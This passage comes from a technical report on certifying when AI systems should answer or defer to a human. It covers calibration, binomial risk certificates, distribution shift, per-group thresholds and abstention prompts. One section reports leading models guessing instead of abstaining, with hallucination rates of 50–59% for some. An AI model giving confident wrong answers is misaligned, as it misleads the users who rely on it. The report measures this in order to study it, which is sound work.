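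2. Because *g* is strictly increasing, *c* ≥ τ exactly when *g*(*c*) ≥ *g*(τ). A threshold of *g*(τ) on the rescaled scores therefore accepts the same answers.
3. Now start from any threshold on the rescaled scores, and let τ be the lowest raw score among the answers it accepts. Every answer with a raw score of τ or more also passes the rescaled threshold, and no answer below τ does. So τ accepts the same answers. (If the rescaled threshold accepts nothing, so does a raw threshold above the highest score.)
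4. Coverage and selective risk depend only on which answers the system accepts. Both scores offer the same choices of accepted answers, so they give the same curve.

Suppose rescaling turns stated confidence scores of 100, 95 and 90 into 0.80, 0.65 and 0.45. The new scores may be much closer to the model's actual accuracy, but accepting every answer scored 0.65 or higher is the same policy as accepting every answer originally scored 95 or higher.

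Rescaling can bring a model's confidence scores closer to its accuracy without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of the ARC questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 68.7 percentage points before rescaling and 3.0 after Platt scaling. An operator can tell from the rescaled scores that a typical answer has about a one-in-four chance of being right, but still can't use them to identify a group of answers worth accepting.

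Another limit of temperature scaling is that a confidence above one half stays above one half, because dividing its positive log-odds by a positive constant leaves them positive. If a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time, the average gap must exceed one half minus its accuracy. This floor limited eight of the 22 pairs. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so its floor was 27.6 points, and the best temperature left a gap of 28.3. Shen reports that all eight came within a point of the floor, but according to the published accuracies, three were 1.5 to 3.0 points above it. Platt scaling avoids the problem because it adds a constant that can move a confidence below one half.

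Isotonic regression, another common method, fits a step function that never decreases. It isn't strictly increasing, because every score on the same step gets the same new value. In Shen's data, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. A better curve requires a different score, such as the one Jung and colleagues built by simulating several annotators.

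### Three certificates in 22 attempts

Shen certifies thresholds with the Clopper–Pearson bound at δ = 5% and divides δ among the distinct confidence levels in the calibration set. At a 20% risk limit, three pairs received a certified threshold:

| Model and question set | Test error at full coverage | Coverage at the certified threshold | Test error among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B on ARC | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
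| Qwen2.5-7B on ARC | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

Both ARC models were well below the limit before they deferred any questions, so the confidence score contributed little. Deferral brought a model from above the limit to below it only on TruthfulQA, where the model deferred more than half of the questions. No pair received a certificate at a 10% limit.

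The procedure must be able to reject every threshold. If a model exceeds the limit at every threshold, a procedure that always selects one will approve a bad threshold on every calibration set, so it cannot keep the chance of that mistake to δ. When the procedure rejects every threshold, all cases go to the fallback, and the system makes no errors of its own but saves no work. Shen calls this the correct default where the stakes are high.

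A refusal doesn't prove that the model's risk is above the limit, because having too few labelled cases can also cause one. With 20 candidate thresholds, which is close to the average here, a threshold that accepts all 200 calibration questions passes the 20% limit only if there are at most 24 errors (12%). A single threshold fixed in advance could pass with up to 30. Strictly, the correction for testing multiple thresholds should cover all 101 scores a model could state, since the scores that appear depend on the sample. That would lower the maximum from 24 errors to 21.

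Llama3.2-1B got 73.6% of the ARC test questions wrong, and its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. More labels would only confirm that it is too weak. Gemma3-12B also was not certified on ARC at the 20% limit, but its error rate on the 1,271 test questions was 10.8%. In about a quarter of 200-question samples, a model with that error rate would make more than the 24 errors allowed. A larger calibration set would very probably have certified it.

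The shortage of evidence is even clearer at the 10% limit. Only Qwen2.5-14B on ARC had a test error below 10% at full coverage. To be certified with 20 thresholds and 200 accepted questions, it could have made at most 8 errors, but its 8.2% error rate would produce about 16. Certifying a model so close to the limit would take roughly 2,000 questions.

The calibration set can give an operator a first indication of whether more labels would help. If the observed error is below the limit but the upper bound is above it, more labels may lead to a certificate. If the observed error is well above the limit at every threshold that accepts a reasonable number of cases, the operator needs a better model or a better score. Some pairs fall in between, such as Gemma3-12B on TruthfulQA. It got 32.9% of the questions wrong, but its confidence ranked its answers better than most models' confidence did.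 A strict threshold might meet the 20% limit, but 200 questions are too few to establish that it does.

In principle, the questions deferred in Shen's study go to a person, but nobody answered them. For Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, the figures above imply that the model would have been right on about 73% of the questions it deferred. Handing them to a reviewer raises the whole system's accuracy only if the reviewer gets more of them right than the model would have.

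### Reusing a threshold on other questions

Shen also took thresholds set on ARC for a 20% limit and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points before rescaling. Only the two Qwen models were certified on ARC at that limit, so the other three cases show uncertified thresholds failing.

| Model | Certified on ARC | Coverage on TruthfulQA | Error on TruthfulQA | Coverage after rescaling | Error after rescaling |
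|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | yes | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | no | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | no | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | no | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | – |

Four of the models kept stating high confidence on questions they often got wrong, so their thresholds let nearly everything through. The rescaled columns use a separate temperature for each question set. Rescaling doesn't change the TruthfulQA curve, but it moves the point where the ARC threshold lands. For Gemma3-12B, the new point was almost acceptable. For Llama3.1-8B, rescaling made no useful difference because confidence carried so little information about errors. Fitting a temperature for TruthfulQA also requires labelled TruthfulQA questions, which could have been used for a new certificate instead.

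The binomial bound holds only if accepted cases in use have the same average chance of error as accepted calibration cases, so distribution shift voids the certificate. Shift can happen in two ways, and the difference matters for repairs. With the four groups from the start of the report, a threshold that accepts 500 cases with a 1% chance of error and 300 with a 5% chance gives a selective risk of 2.5%. If the mix changes to 300 and 500, selective risk rises to 3.5%, although the system is as reliable as before on each kind of case. If the mix stays the same but the error rate in the 5% group rises to 20%, selective risk rises to 8.1%.

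### Repairs for distribution shift

**Reweighting** corrects for a change in the mix of cases. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to its group's share of cases in use divided by that group's share of the calibration set. In the example, cases from the 1% group get a weight of 0.6 and cases from the 5% group get a weight of 1.67. The expected number of errors is then 5 × 0.6 + 15 × 1.67 = 28 among 800 weighted cases, so the estimated error rate is the correct 3.5%.

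The ordinary binomial bound doesn't apply to weighted counts. One solution is to keep each calibration case with probability proportional to its weight. Here, that keeps all 300 cases from the 5% group and about 180 of the 500 from the 1% group. The roughly 480 cases kept have the same mix as the cases in use, so the binomial bound applies again, but to a smaller sample.

Reweighting needs no labels for the new cases, but it makes three strong assumptions. The chance of error must stay the same for each kind of case. Every kind of case met in use must also appear in the calibration set, because weighting cannot make up for missing examples. Finally, the weights must be right, although the operator has to estimate them from unlabelled cases. ARC fails the first two conditions when used to calibrate for TruthfulQA. An answer with a stated confidence of 95 is much more likely to be wrong on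 TruthfulQA than on ARC, and ARC has few if any questions designed around popular misconceptions.

**Recertification** starts again with labelled cases from the new source. It works for both kinds of shift, provided that the new cases are a random sample of future cases and that conditions stay the same until the next certificate. In Shen's results, the ARC threshold gave Qwen2.5-14B an error rate of 21.3% on TruthfulQA. A threshold certified on 200 TruthfulQA questions reduced this to 14.2%, but cut coverage from 99.8% to 43.6%. Qwen2.5-7B got no certificate for TruthfulQA, which is better than running it with an error rate of 30.8%.

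Labeling takes the most work. Reviewers label deferred cases as part of their job, but the certificate covers accepted cases, so someone has to check a random sample of those as well. If a new certificate is issued each month at δ = 5%, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve certificates approves a bad threshold could be as high as 60%. Keeping that chance to 5% over the whole year means dividing δ by 12, which raises the number of error-free cases needed for a 5% risk limit from 59 to 107.

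Monitoring can limit how long a bad threshold stays in use, though it doesn't restore a certificate. Suppose an auditor checks 50 randomly chosen accepted cases each week and stops the system after finding seven or more errors. If selective risk jumps from 5% to 20%, the first weekly check has about a 90% chance of catching it. If the risk stays at 5%, the same rule has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The rule is suitable only if correct answers become available quickly and the errors made before the alarm are tolerable.

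Some operators monitor only confidence or coverage, which needs no labels. This works if harder cases lower the confidence scores, but in the transfer test they often did not. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 99.8% of the TruthfulQA questions and got 30.8% of them wrong, so a check for falling coverage would not have detected the problem.

### Confidence targets in the prompt

All the thresholds so far are applied from outside the model. A developer can also try to get the model itself to abstain when it is unsure. Common grading methods discourage this by giving no credit for abstaining when a guess might earn a point. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI models, pointed out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question.

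Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, together with a confidence target *t*. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*, so the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above *t*. An equivalent version gives 0 for an abstention and deducts *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. At a target of 0.9, the deduction is nine times the score for a correct answer. This is Chow's rule with a rejection threshold of 1 − *t*, except that the model has to apply it to its own answers.

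Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether open models do so. The main experiments used short factual questions and 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of training. Moon varied the target and, separately, added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the share of questions on which the models abstained.

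| Model | Rule only, target 0.5 | Rule only, target 0.9 | With the extra line, target 0.5 | With the extra line, target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

At a target of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Changing the target had almost no effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it, even though a model that follows the rule should abstain at least as often when the target is higher.

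High abstention could hide some of the effect, since a rate of 93% leaves little room to rise. It could also be consistent with the rule if a model believed that nearly all its answers were probably wrong. With the extra line, OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of 500 questions at a target of 0.5, and when Moon required it to answer those questions, it was right only 32% of the time. But Phi-4's abstention rate had plenty of room to rise and still moved by less than three points. Without the extra line, a model sometimes declined to answer a question at one target and then answered it at a higher one, which no fixed estimate of its own accuracy could justify. This happened on up to 40% of the questions, depending on the version.

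Moon then removed the need for the model to estimate anything. The prompt showed the model one of its own answers, the probability that the answer was correct and the target, then asked whether to submit the answer. On a measure where 1 means that decisions follow the rule exactly and 0 means that the target has no effect, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models did much better, with 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4. Yet both barely changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions, so applying the rule to a supplied probability did not mean that they applied it to their own uncertainty.

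An external threshold gave better control. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, rescaled the probability using labelled questions, and accepted the answer only if the rescaled probability exceeded the target. Coverage fell as the target rose, as it should, from 46% at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, the accepted answers were right 71% of the time, and the method scored clearly higher than the "I abstain" line, which let through only 7% of answers. At the two higher targets, the difference in score was small or uncertain.

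These thresholds are not certified, and they had the same problem under distribution shift. When Moon fitted the rescaling on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, the method scored worse at a target of 0.75 than abstaining on every question. Fitting on PopQA and applying the rescaling to TriviaQA was safer because the rescaled confidence scores were too low.

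Moon also trained OLMo 3 to abstain according to the stated target, using examples with targets of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a lower target that it had not seen in training. A version trained on four targets answered fewer questions as the target rose, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It was still fragile, because asking it to keep its reply to a few words raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 to 93%.

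The tests cover open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Frontier models may respond better, since Moon reports that the four in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored lower than a policy of always abstaining.

### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience measures what leading models do without a stated target. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, which models answer without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. This estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one.

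On October 28, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, had rates of 50%. On November 17, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, also at maximum effort. In September, on an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

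Unlike selective risk, the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. A model that knows nearly everything can guess on most of the few remaining questions and still have a low selective risk. A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, correct answers raise the net score, wrong answers lower it and abstentions have no effect.

Since a wrong answer cancels out a correct one, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. About 12% of its responses are therefore wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

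The same arithmetic gives approximate figures for other models if we count partly correct answers as abstentions. The last column shows the result if each wrong answer lost nine times as many points as a correct one gains, which is the penalty for a confidence target of 0.9.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Selective risk | Score with the ninefold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
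| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% | +16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% | +29 |

Fable 5.2 leads when a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains. With the ninefold penalty, it would score lower than a model that never answered, and Argon would outscore it despite having far less knowledge. The test did not apply that penalty, and stating it in the prompt might have changed how often the models answered.

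## Separate certificates for each tool, label or patient group

A certificate for a whole system bounds its average error rate, so a system can be certified even if it handles one group of cases badly. Suppose a customer-service assistant uses two tools. Of the 1,000 calls it accepts, 900 look up an order and 2% of those are wrong, while 100 issue a refund and 20% of those are wrong. That makes 18 + 20 = 38 errors, or 3.8%. If these calls were the calibration set, the assistant would be certified for a 5% error limit at δ = 5%, even though one refund in five is wrong.

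A pooled limit allows higher error rates in smaller groups. If a group makes up a share *p* of the accepted cases and the overall error rate is at most α, the group's own error rate can be as high as α ÷ *p* if every error falls in that group. For refunds, this is 5% ÷ 0.1 = 50%. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) prove the same bound in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* for the separate fields of a tool call, such as the account that receives a payment. Fields like the receiving account made up about 12% of their data, so a 1% limit across all fields would still allow an error rate of about 8% in those fields. An operator could protect refunds by tightening the pooled limit to 0.5%, but that would also defer many order look-ups that were already reliable.

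An operator can certify each tool, label or patient group separately. With *J* groups, the operator tests each one at level δ ÷ *J*, so by the union bound the certificates all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. If a group fails its test, the operator sends all its cases to the fallback. A small group may fail for lack of evidence, even if the system handles it well.

### The chance of getting a certificate

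Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, call the chance of passing "availability". It is the probability that a calibration set of a given size will approve a threshold that is in fact good enough. For one group and one threshold fixed in advance, let *n* be the number of accepted calibration cases, *r* the true error rate among them and γ = δ ÷ *J* the level of the test. The calculation takes two steps:

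1. Find *e*\*, the largest number of errors among the *n* cases that still passes the binomial test for the limit α at level γ.
2. Availability is the probability that a binomial count with *n* cases and the true rate *r* is at most *e*\*. If even zero errors would not pass, availability is zero.

Suppose the error limit is 10%, γ is 5% and the true error rate is 5%. With 29 accepted cases, the threshold passes only if none is wrong. This happens 23% of the time, so the operator usually gets no certificate even though the true error rate is half the limit. With 179 accepted cases, the threshold passes with up to 11 errors. About 9 are expected, and the threshold passes 81% of the time.

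The table gives the number of accepted cases each group needs for 80% availability. The last column multiplies this by the number of groups.

| Groups | Level of each test | Accepted cases per group | Accepted cases in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 1% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 0.01% | 600 | 300,000 |

These sample sizes use δ = 5%, divided equally among the groups, but most of Priye and colleagues' experiments use δ = 10%. At 10%, a single group would need about 130 cases. Each group has an 80% chance of getting a certificate, so with fifty groups the operator can expect about forty, and the chance of getting all fifty is about 1 in 70,000.

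The margin between the true error rate and the limit has a much larger effect on the number of cases per group. With fifty groups, raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% raises the requirement from 450 cases to 13,407. A normal approximation shows why:

√*n* ≈ (*z* √(α(1 − α)) + 0.84 √(*r*(1 − *r*))) ÷ (α − *r*)

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations that leaves a tail of γ, and 0.84 is the matching number for an availability of 80%. The margin, α − *r*, is squared in the denominator, so cutting it from five points to one multiplies *n* by roughly 25. The number of groups affects only *z*, which rises from 1.64 for one group to 3.72 for five hundred.

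*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, estimates that certification requires about 50 answered cases for a 30% error limit but 2,660 for a 20% limit. Since the system answers only a tenth of cases, 2,660 answers would take about 26,600 patients. A stricter threshold can widen the margin below the error limit, but it also accepts fewer cases, so the strictest threshold is not always the most likely to pass.

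### Cases that are not independent, and groups nobody has seen

All these sizes assume that the cases are independent. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested this assumption on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Only 49% of the fields were correct. Errors tended to occur on the same receipts, which roughly halved the effective size of the calibration set. Gurram divided the fields into three groups by how clearly each value matched a place on the page, and certified each group at a 10% error limit.

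| What counts as an independent case | Coverage | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Each field | 17.1% | 6.8% |
| Each field, with a correction for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| Each receipt | 6.0% | 2.0% |

Only the last row relies on an assumption that fits the data, and its certificate bounds the average error rate per receipt, not per field. Separate thresholds did better than a pooled one on these receipts, where it was hard for the pooled threshold to pass at all. The pooled threshold accepted more on easier documents, and separate thresholds also lost their advantage when other models processed the same receipts.

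In the rare-disease study, the system's errors clustered by disease, so the answered cases across 207 diagnoses carried as much information as 268 to 322 independent ones. Even with a certificate designed for clustered data, the risk exceeded the intended level on 11% to 44% of splits when the test diseases were absent from calibration. Clinics will routinely see such diseases, and they cannot certify a group for which they have no cases. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) found that a cautious correction for new groups eliminated almost all coverage and still offered no guarantee for groups outside the calibration data.

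### Merging groups to recover coverage

An operator with too few cases per group can merge some groups and certify each merged unit. Priye and colleagues fix the number of units and look for the grouping that lets the operator certify the most traffic. They score each unit by multiplying its share of traffic by its availability. To form the units, they sort the groups by estimated error rate and cut the sorted list into consecutive runs, each of which becomes a unit. They find the best cuts with dynamic programming, which builds the best division of the first *b* groups into *j* runs by adding one final run to a best division of a shorter initial part of the list into *j* − 1 runs.

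The table compares simulation results for three ways of choosing the merger. The baseline, support balancing, divides the same list into units with roughly equal numbers of cases.

| How the planner chooses | Mean gain in coverage | Better / equal / worse than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| With the true traffic and error rates | 15.7 points | 1,366 / 446 / 33 |
| Directly from estimated rates | 0.5 points | 581 / 832 / 432 |
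| From estimated rates, with held-out selection | 6.0 points | 744 / 375 / 221 |

The last row comes from a different set of simulations, so 6.0 divided by 15.7 is not the share of the ideal gain that held-out selection recovers.

Direct planning fails because it favours groupings whose estimated error rates happen to be too low. An uncorrected search for a threshold fails for the same reason. With 500 groups, where each estimate rests on very few cases, direct planning lost 6.6 points on average. Held-out selection uses half the planning labels to build eight candidate groupings and the other half to choose among them. Certification of the chosen units then uses a third, untouched set of labels, so a poor choice reduces coverage but does not invalidate the certificates.

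A minority of large gains accounts for much of the 6.0-point average, and the median gain was only about 0.1 points. Most of the benefit came from choosing the grouping on separate data, which added 4.8 points in a comparison with the candidates held fixed. Adding the three designed groupings to five random ones added only 0.3 points. Sorting by estimated reliability did not help on average. Balanced units built from that order certified 24.9% of traffic, compared with 28.2% for those built from a random order.

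Dividing δ unequally looks more promising than refining the groupings. A group that passes easily can still pass with a smaller share, which leaves more for a group that is close to passing. The certificates stay valid if the shares add up to no more than δ and the operator fixes them before seeing the certification data. The best division added 3.8 points of coverage when planned with the true error rates and 1.1 points when planned with estimates.

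All the planners also calculate availability as if the number of accepted cases always equalled its expected value. Suppose a unit needs 29 error-free cases and the threshold accepts, on average, half of 58. If the system makes no errors, the planners calculate a 100% chance of a certificate, but there is only about a 55% chance that at least 29 cases will clear the threshold.

### Results on real tasks

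Outside simulation, Priye and colleagues trained 30 models to sort customer messages by intent and tested each with two different numbers of units. Held-out selection beat support balancing in 59 of the 60 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.5 to 21 points depending on the dataset and type of model. Its results against random groupings were mixed.

Experiments on four other tasks, with one trained model for each, also measured certified coverage. They show how much coverage an operator loses by requiring a separate certificate for every group.

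| Task and groups | 20% limit, one certificate | 20% limit, one per group | 10% limit, one certificate | 10% limit, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, 4 categories | 79% | 41% | 17% | 9% |
| Comment moderation, 5 policy labels | 100% | 91% | 97% | 85% |
| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 100% | 72% | 52% | 46% |
| Film recommendations, 18 genres | 65% | 47% | 32% | 4% |

Splitting one group into several can raise coverage, because each group gets its own threshold. For film recommendations at the 20% limit, coverage rises from 65% with one group to 79% with two. It falls again as the groups become too small.

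The guarantee a group-wise certificate gives depends on how the groups and errors are defined. The lesion groups are the classes that the model predicts, so a certificate for melanoma would limit how often the model is wrong when it reports a melanoma, but not how many melanomas it misses. In the moderation task, blocking a toxic comment counted as correct even if the model gave the wrong policy label, so the certificates do not show that the labels are right.

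Merging also changes what a certificate guarantees. A merged unit's certificate bounds the average error across its groups, so merging refunds with order look-ups would bring back the original problem. Priye and colleagues tested a ban on merging across scenarios, using a set of voice-assistant messages that its creators had divided into 18 scenarios. The ban reduced coverage by 17 to 25 points, and even then, fewer than six of the 18 scenarios had any certified unit on average. Priye and colleagues recommend keeping groups separate where a law or a concern about fairness defines them, or agreeing in advance which mergers are acceptable.

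### Retreating from a small group to a larger one

Another approach keeps the small groups but falls back on larger ones when necessary. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) arrange groups in a tree, with all cases at the top, subjects below and difficulty levels within each subject. The system first checks a case against the threshold for its most specific group. If that group has no certificate, or the case falls short of the threshold, the system tries the next group up. It abstains if the case meets none of the thresholds.

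The cases that reach a larger group are harder than average because the easy ones have already been handled at the level of smaller groups. Salem and colleagues therefore calibrate each larger group only on the cases left over. Strictly, this requires separate calibration data for each level of the tree, which lowered coverage by 0.6 to 5.5 points in their tests. Their default reuses the same data across levels, which adds a small term to the guarantee.

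A test of the method used science questions, with a 10% error limit and δ = 5%. The questions all covered one subject, so the smaller groups were three difficulty levels.

| Model and method | Coverage | Average error | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one threshold | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B, with retreat | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one threshold | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9% |
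| Llama-3.1-8B, with retreat | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |

With an average error of 2% under a 10% limit, the method deferred many more questions than necessary. Its guarantee also has gaps, because the proof divides δ among the groups but not among the 100 thresholds tried for each group, and the search doesn't stop at the first failure. A group of the minimum size, 30, could be certified only if δ were not divided. With five groups in the tree, even a group with no errors needs 44 accepted cases.

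A guarantee for the cases each threshold accepts is not a guarantee for each group. A refund that fails the refund threshold could still pass the general one. The general certificate would bound only the average error of everything accepted at that step, which could hide a high error rate among refunds if they were a small share of those cases.

Separate thresholds without any retreat showed a clearer advantage when the mix of cases changed. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard ones to half. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama, while with separate thresholds it never did. They defined difficulty by the same confidence score that set the thresholds, which could exaggerate the effect. When they defined it by another model's score, the single threshold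 still failed in 31% and 36% of trials, against 2% with separate thresholds. A limit that holds in every group also holds for any mixture of the groups, as long as the error rate within each group stays the same.

Rahman and colleagues take a simpler approach, setting a threshold for each type of field but pooling the rarest high-risk types. Their basic guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, and with *n* calibration examples the lowest limit it can support is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). A 1% limit therefore needs at least 99 examples, compared with 299 error-free ones for a high-probability certificate at δ = 5%. Credentials such as passwords appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, so they went into the pool, where the guarantee covers only the average across the pooled types.

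*SKILL.nb* (2026), a system for automated workflows, instead blends each group's own threshold with the pooled one. In a group with *n* cases, the group's threshold has a weight of *n* ÷ (*n* + *n*₀), and the pooled threshold has the rest. If *n*₀ is 100, the weights for a group with 25 cases are 20% and 80%. This avoids a sudden switch between the two thresholds, but the blended threshold is not certified.

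### When deferral helps some groups more than others

Certificates for each group also address a problem with uncertified thresholds. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that deferring more cases could widen the gap in accuracy between groups. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, reducing overall coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold tightened.

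Accuracy can fall in this way when a model has learned a misleading shortcut. Chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lungs often show a chest tube, so a model may learn to use the tube as a sign of fluid. It can then be wrong with high confidence about patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom have not yet been treated. Jones and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any deferral, stricter thresholds raised accuracy in all of them.

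Later work has looked at coverage as well as accuracy. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score has the same distribution in each group. For models that match images to text, they compared the best answer's raw score with its lead over the runner-up.

On photographs of birds against land or water, the lead left the least-covered group 13 to 22 points below the overall coverage of about 80%. The raw score reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by about 2 points. On a second set of images, the raw score raised error in the worst group by 5 to 7 points. For one model, it offered no better trade-off than adding random noise to the lead, which also evens out coverage but does so by making the lead less informative.

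A certificate for each group caps that group's error rate but lets coverage differ between groups, so people in a group that the system handles badly will wait for a human decision more often. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which predicts whether pupils will answer questions correctly, found that abstention rates differed more by age than by gender. They were 15–18% for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones, but 19–22% for all recorded genders.

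The effect on people also depends on what information the reviewer receives. The system in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) defers some confident predictions because they appear discriminatory. It looks for rules that link a group to worse outcomes, then compares the person with similar people from other groups. The reviewer sees the rule and the comparison, which provide more information than a low confidence score. However, when a prediction looks both unfair and uncertain, the system reverses it without human review.

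Giving every group the same guarantee can still produce unequal outcomes. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) studies conformal prediction, which guarantees how often a set of candidate answers will include the correct one. Using a separate threshold for each group protected the worst group's inclusion rate but usually widened the difference in set size between groups. The paper cites an experiment in which people made decisions using such sets. Equalising the inclusion rate across groups produced the largest gap in outcomes of any rule tested, because some groups received larger, less useful sets.

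### What a guarantee can say about a single case

Making the groups ever smaller does not lead to a guarantee for each case, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. They imagine a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, using ranges that are right for 95% of patients overall. The ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right for enough older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%. Each patient would prefer a 95% guarantee given their own age, history and symptoms. Earlier work had proved that, without assumptions about the data, any method that offers this guarantee must give ranges of infinite average length whenever exact patient records do not recur.

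Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a similar result for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an automated answer is wrong. Suppose there are two worlds. In one, every case has a 5% chance of error. In the other, 5% of cases are certain to go wrong and the rest are certain to go right, with no pattern to distinguish them. If no input appears twice, both worlds produce the same kind of data, so collecting more data cannot show which world we are in, even though a particular case's chance of error is 5% in the first and either 0% or 100% in the second.

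An interval for that chance has to allow for both possibilities, and for others in between. If every case really does have a 5% chance of error, Barber's formula implies that a 95% interval will be at least 50 percentage points long on average, however many labelled cases the operator has. By contrast, 10,000 labelled cases are enough to estimate the average error rate to within about half a percentage point.

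A guarantee for every subgroup above a certain size is almost as demanding. Suppose the doctor wants 95% of ranges to be right in every subgroup that contains at least 10% of patients. One solution is to make 99.5% of all ranges right, because even if every miss fell in one such subgroup, at most 5% of its ranges would be wrong. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without assumptions. Guarantees become practical again if the operator limits the subgroups in advance, for example to named groups or to sets of patients who are similar on a chosen measure. More complicated subgroups require more data.

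"Reliable on this instance" can mean several things. For a refund, it could mean that at most 5% of accepted refunds are wrong, which a group certificate can support. It could also mean that at most 5% are wrong among accepted refunds of similar size and for similar reasons. A certificate can support this narrower claim if the operator chose the measure of similarity beforehand and has enough examples. An exact request that arrives thousands of times can form its own group.

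Claiming that a particular refund has a 3% chance of being wrong requires a further assumption, such as that the chance of error changes smoothly between similar requests. More data can make the estimate more precise, but the estimate will still be wrong if the assumption is false. Checking the refund against the payment record doesn't need that assumption, because it tests the decision itself.

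## Kidney allocation: certifying an action

The certificates described so far limit an error rate. A certificate can also establish which of two actions has the lower expected loss, even when neither is very likely to be right. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the allocation of donated kidneys in the United States.

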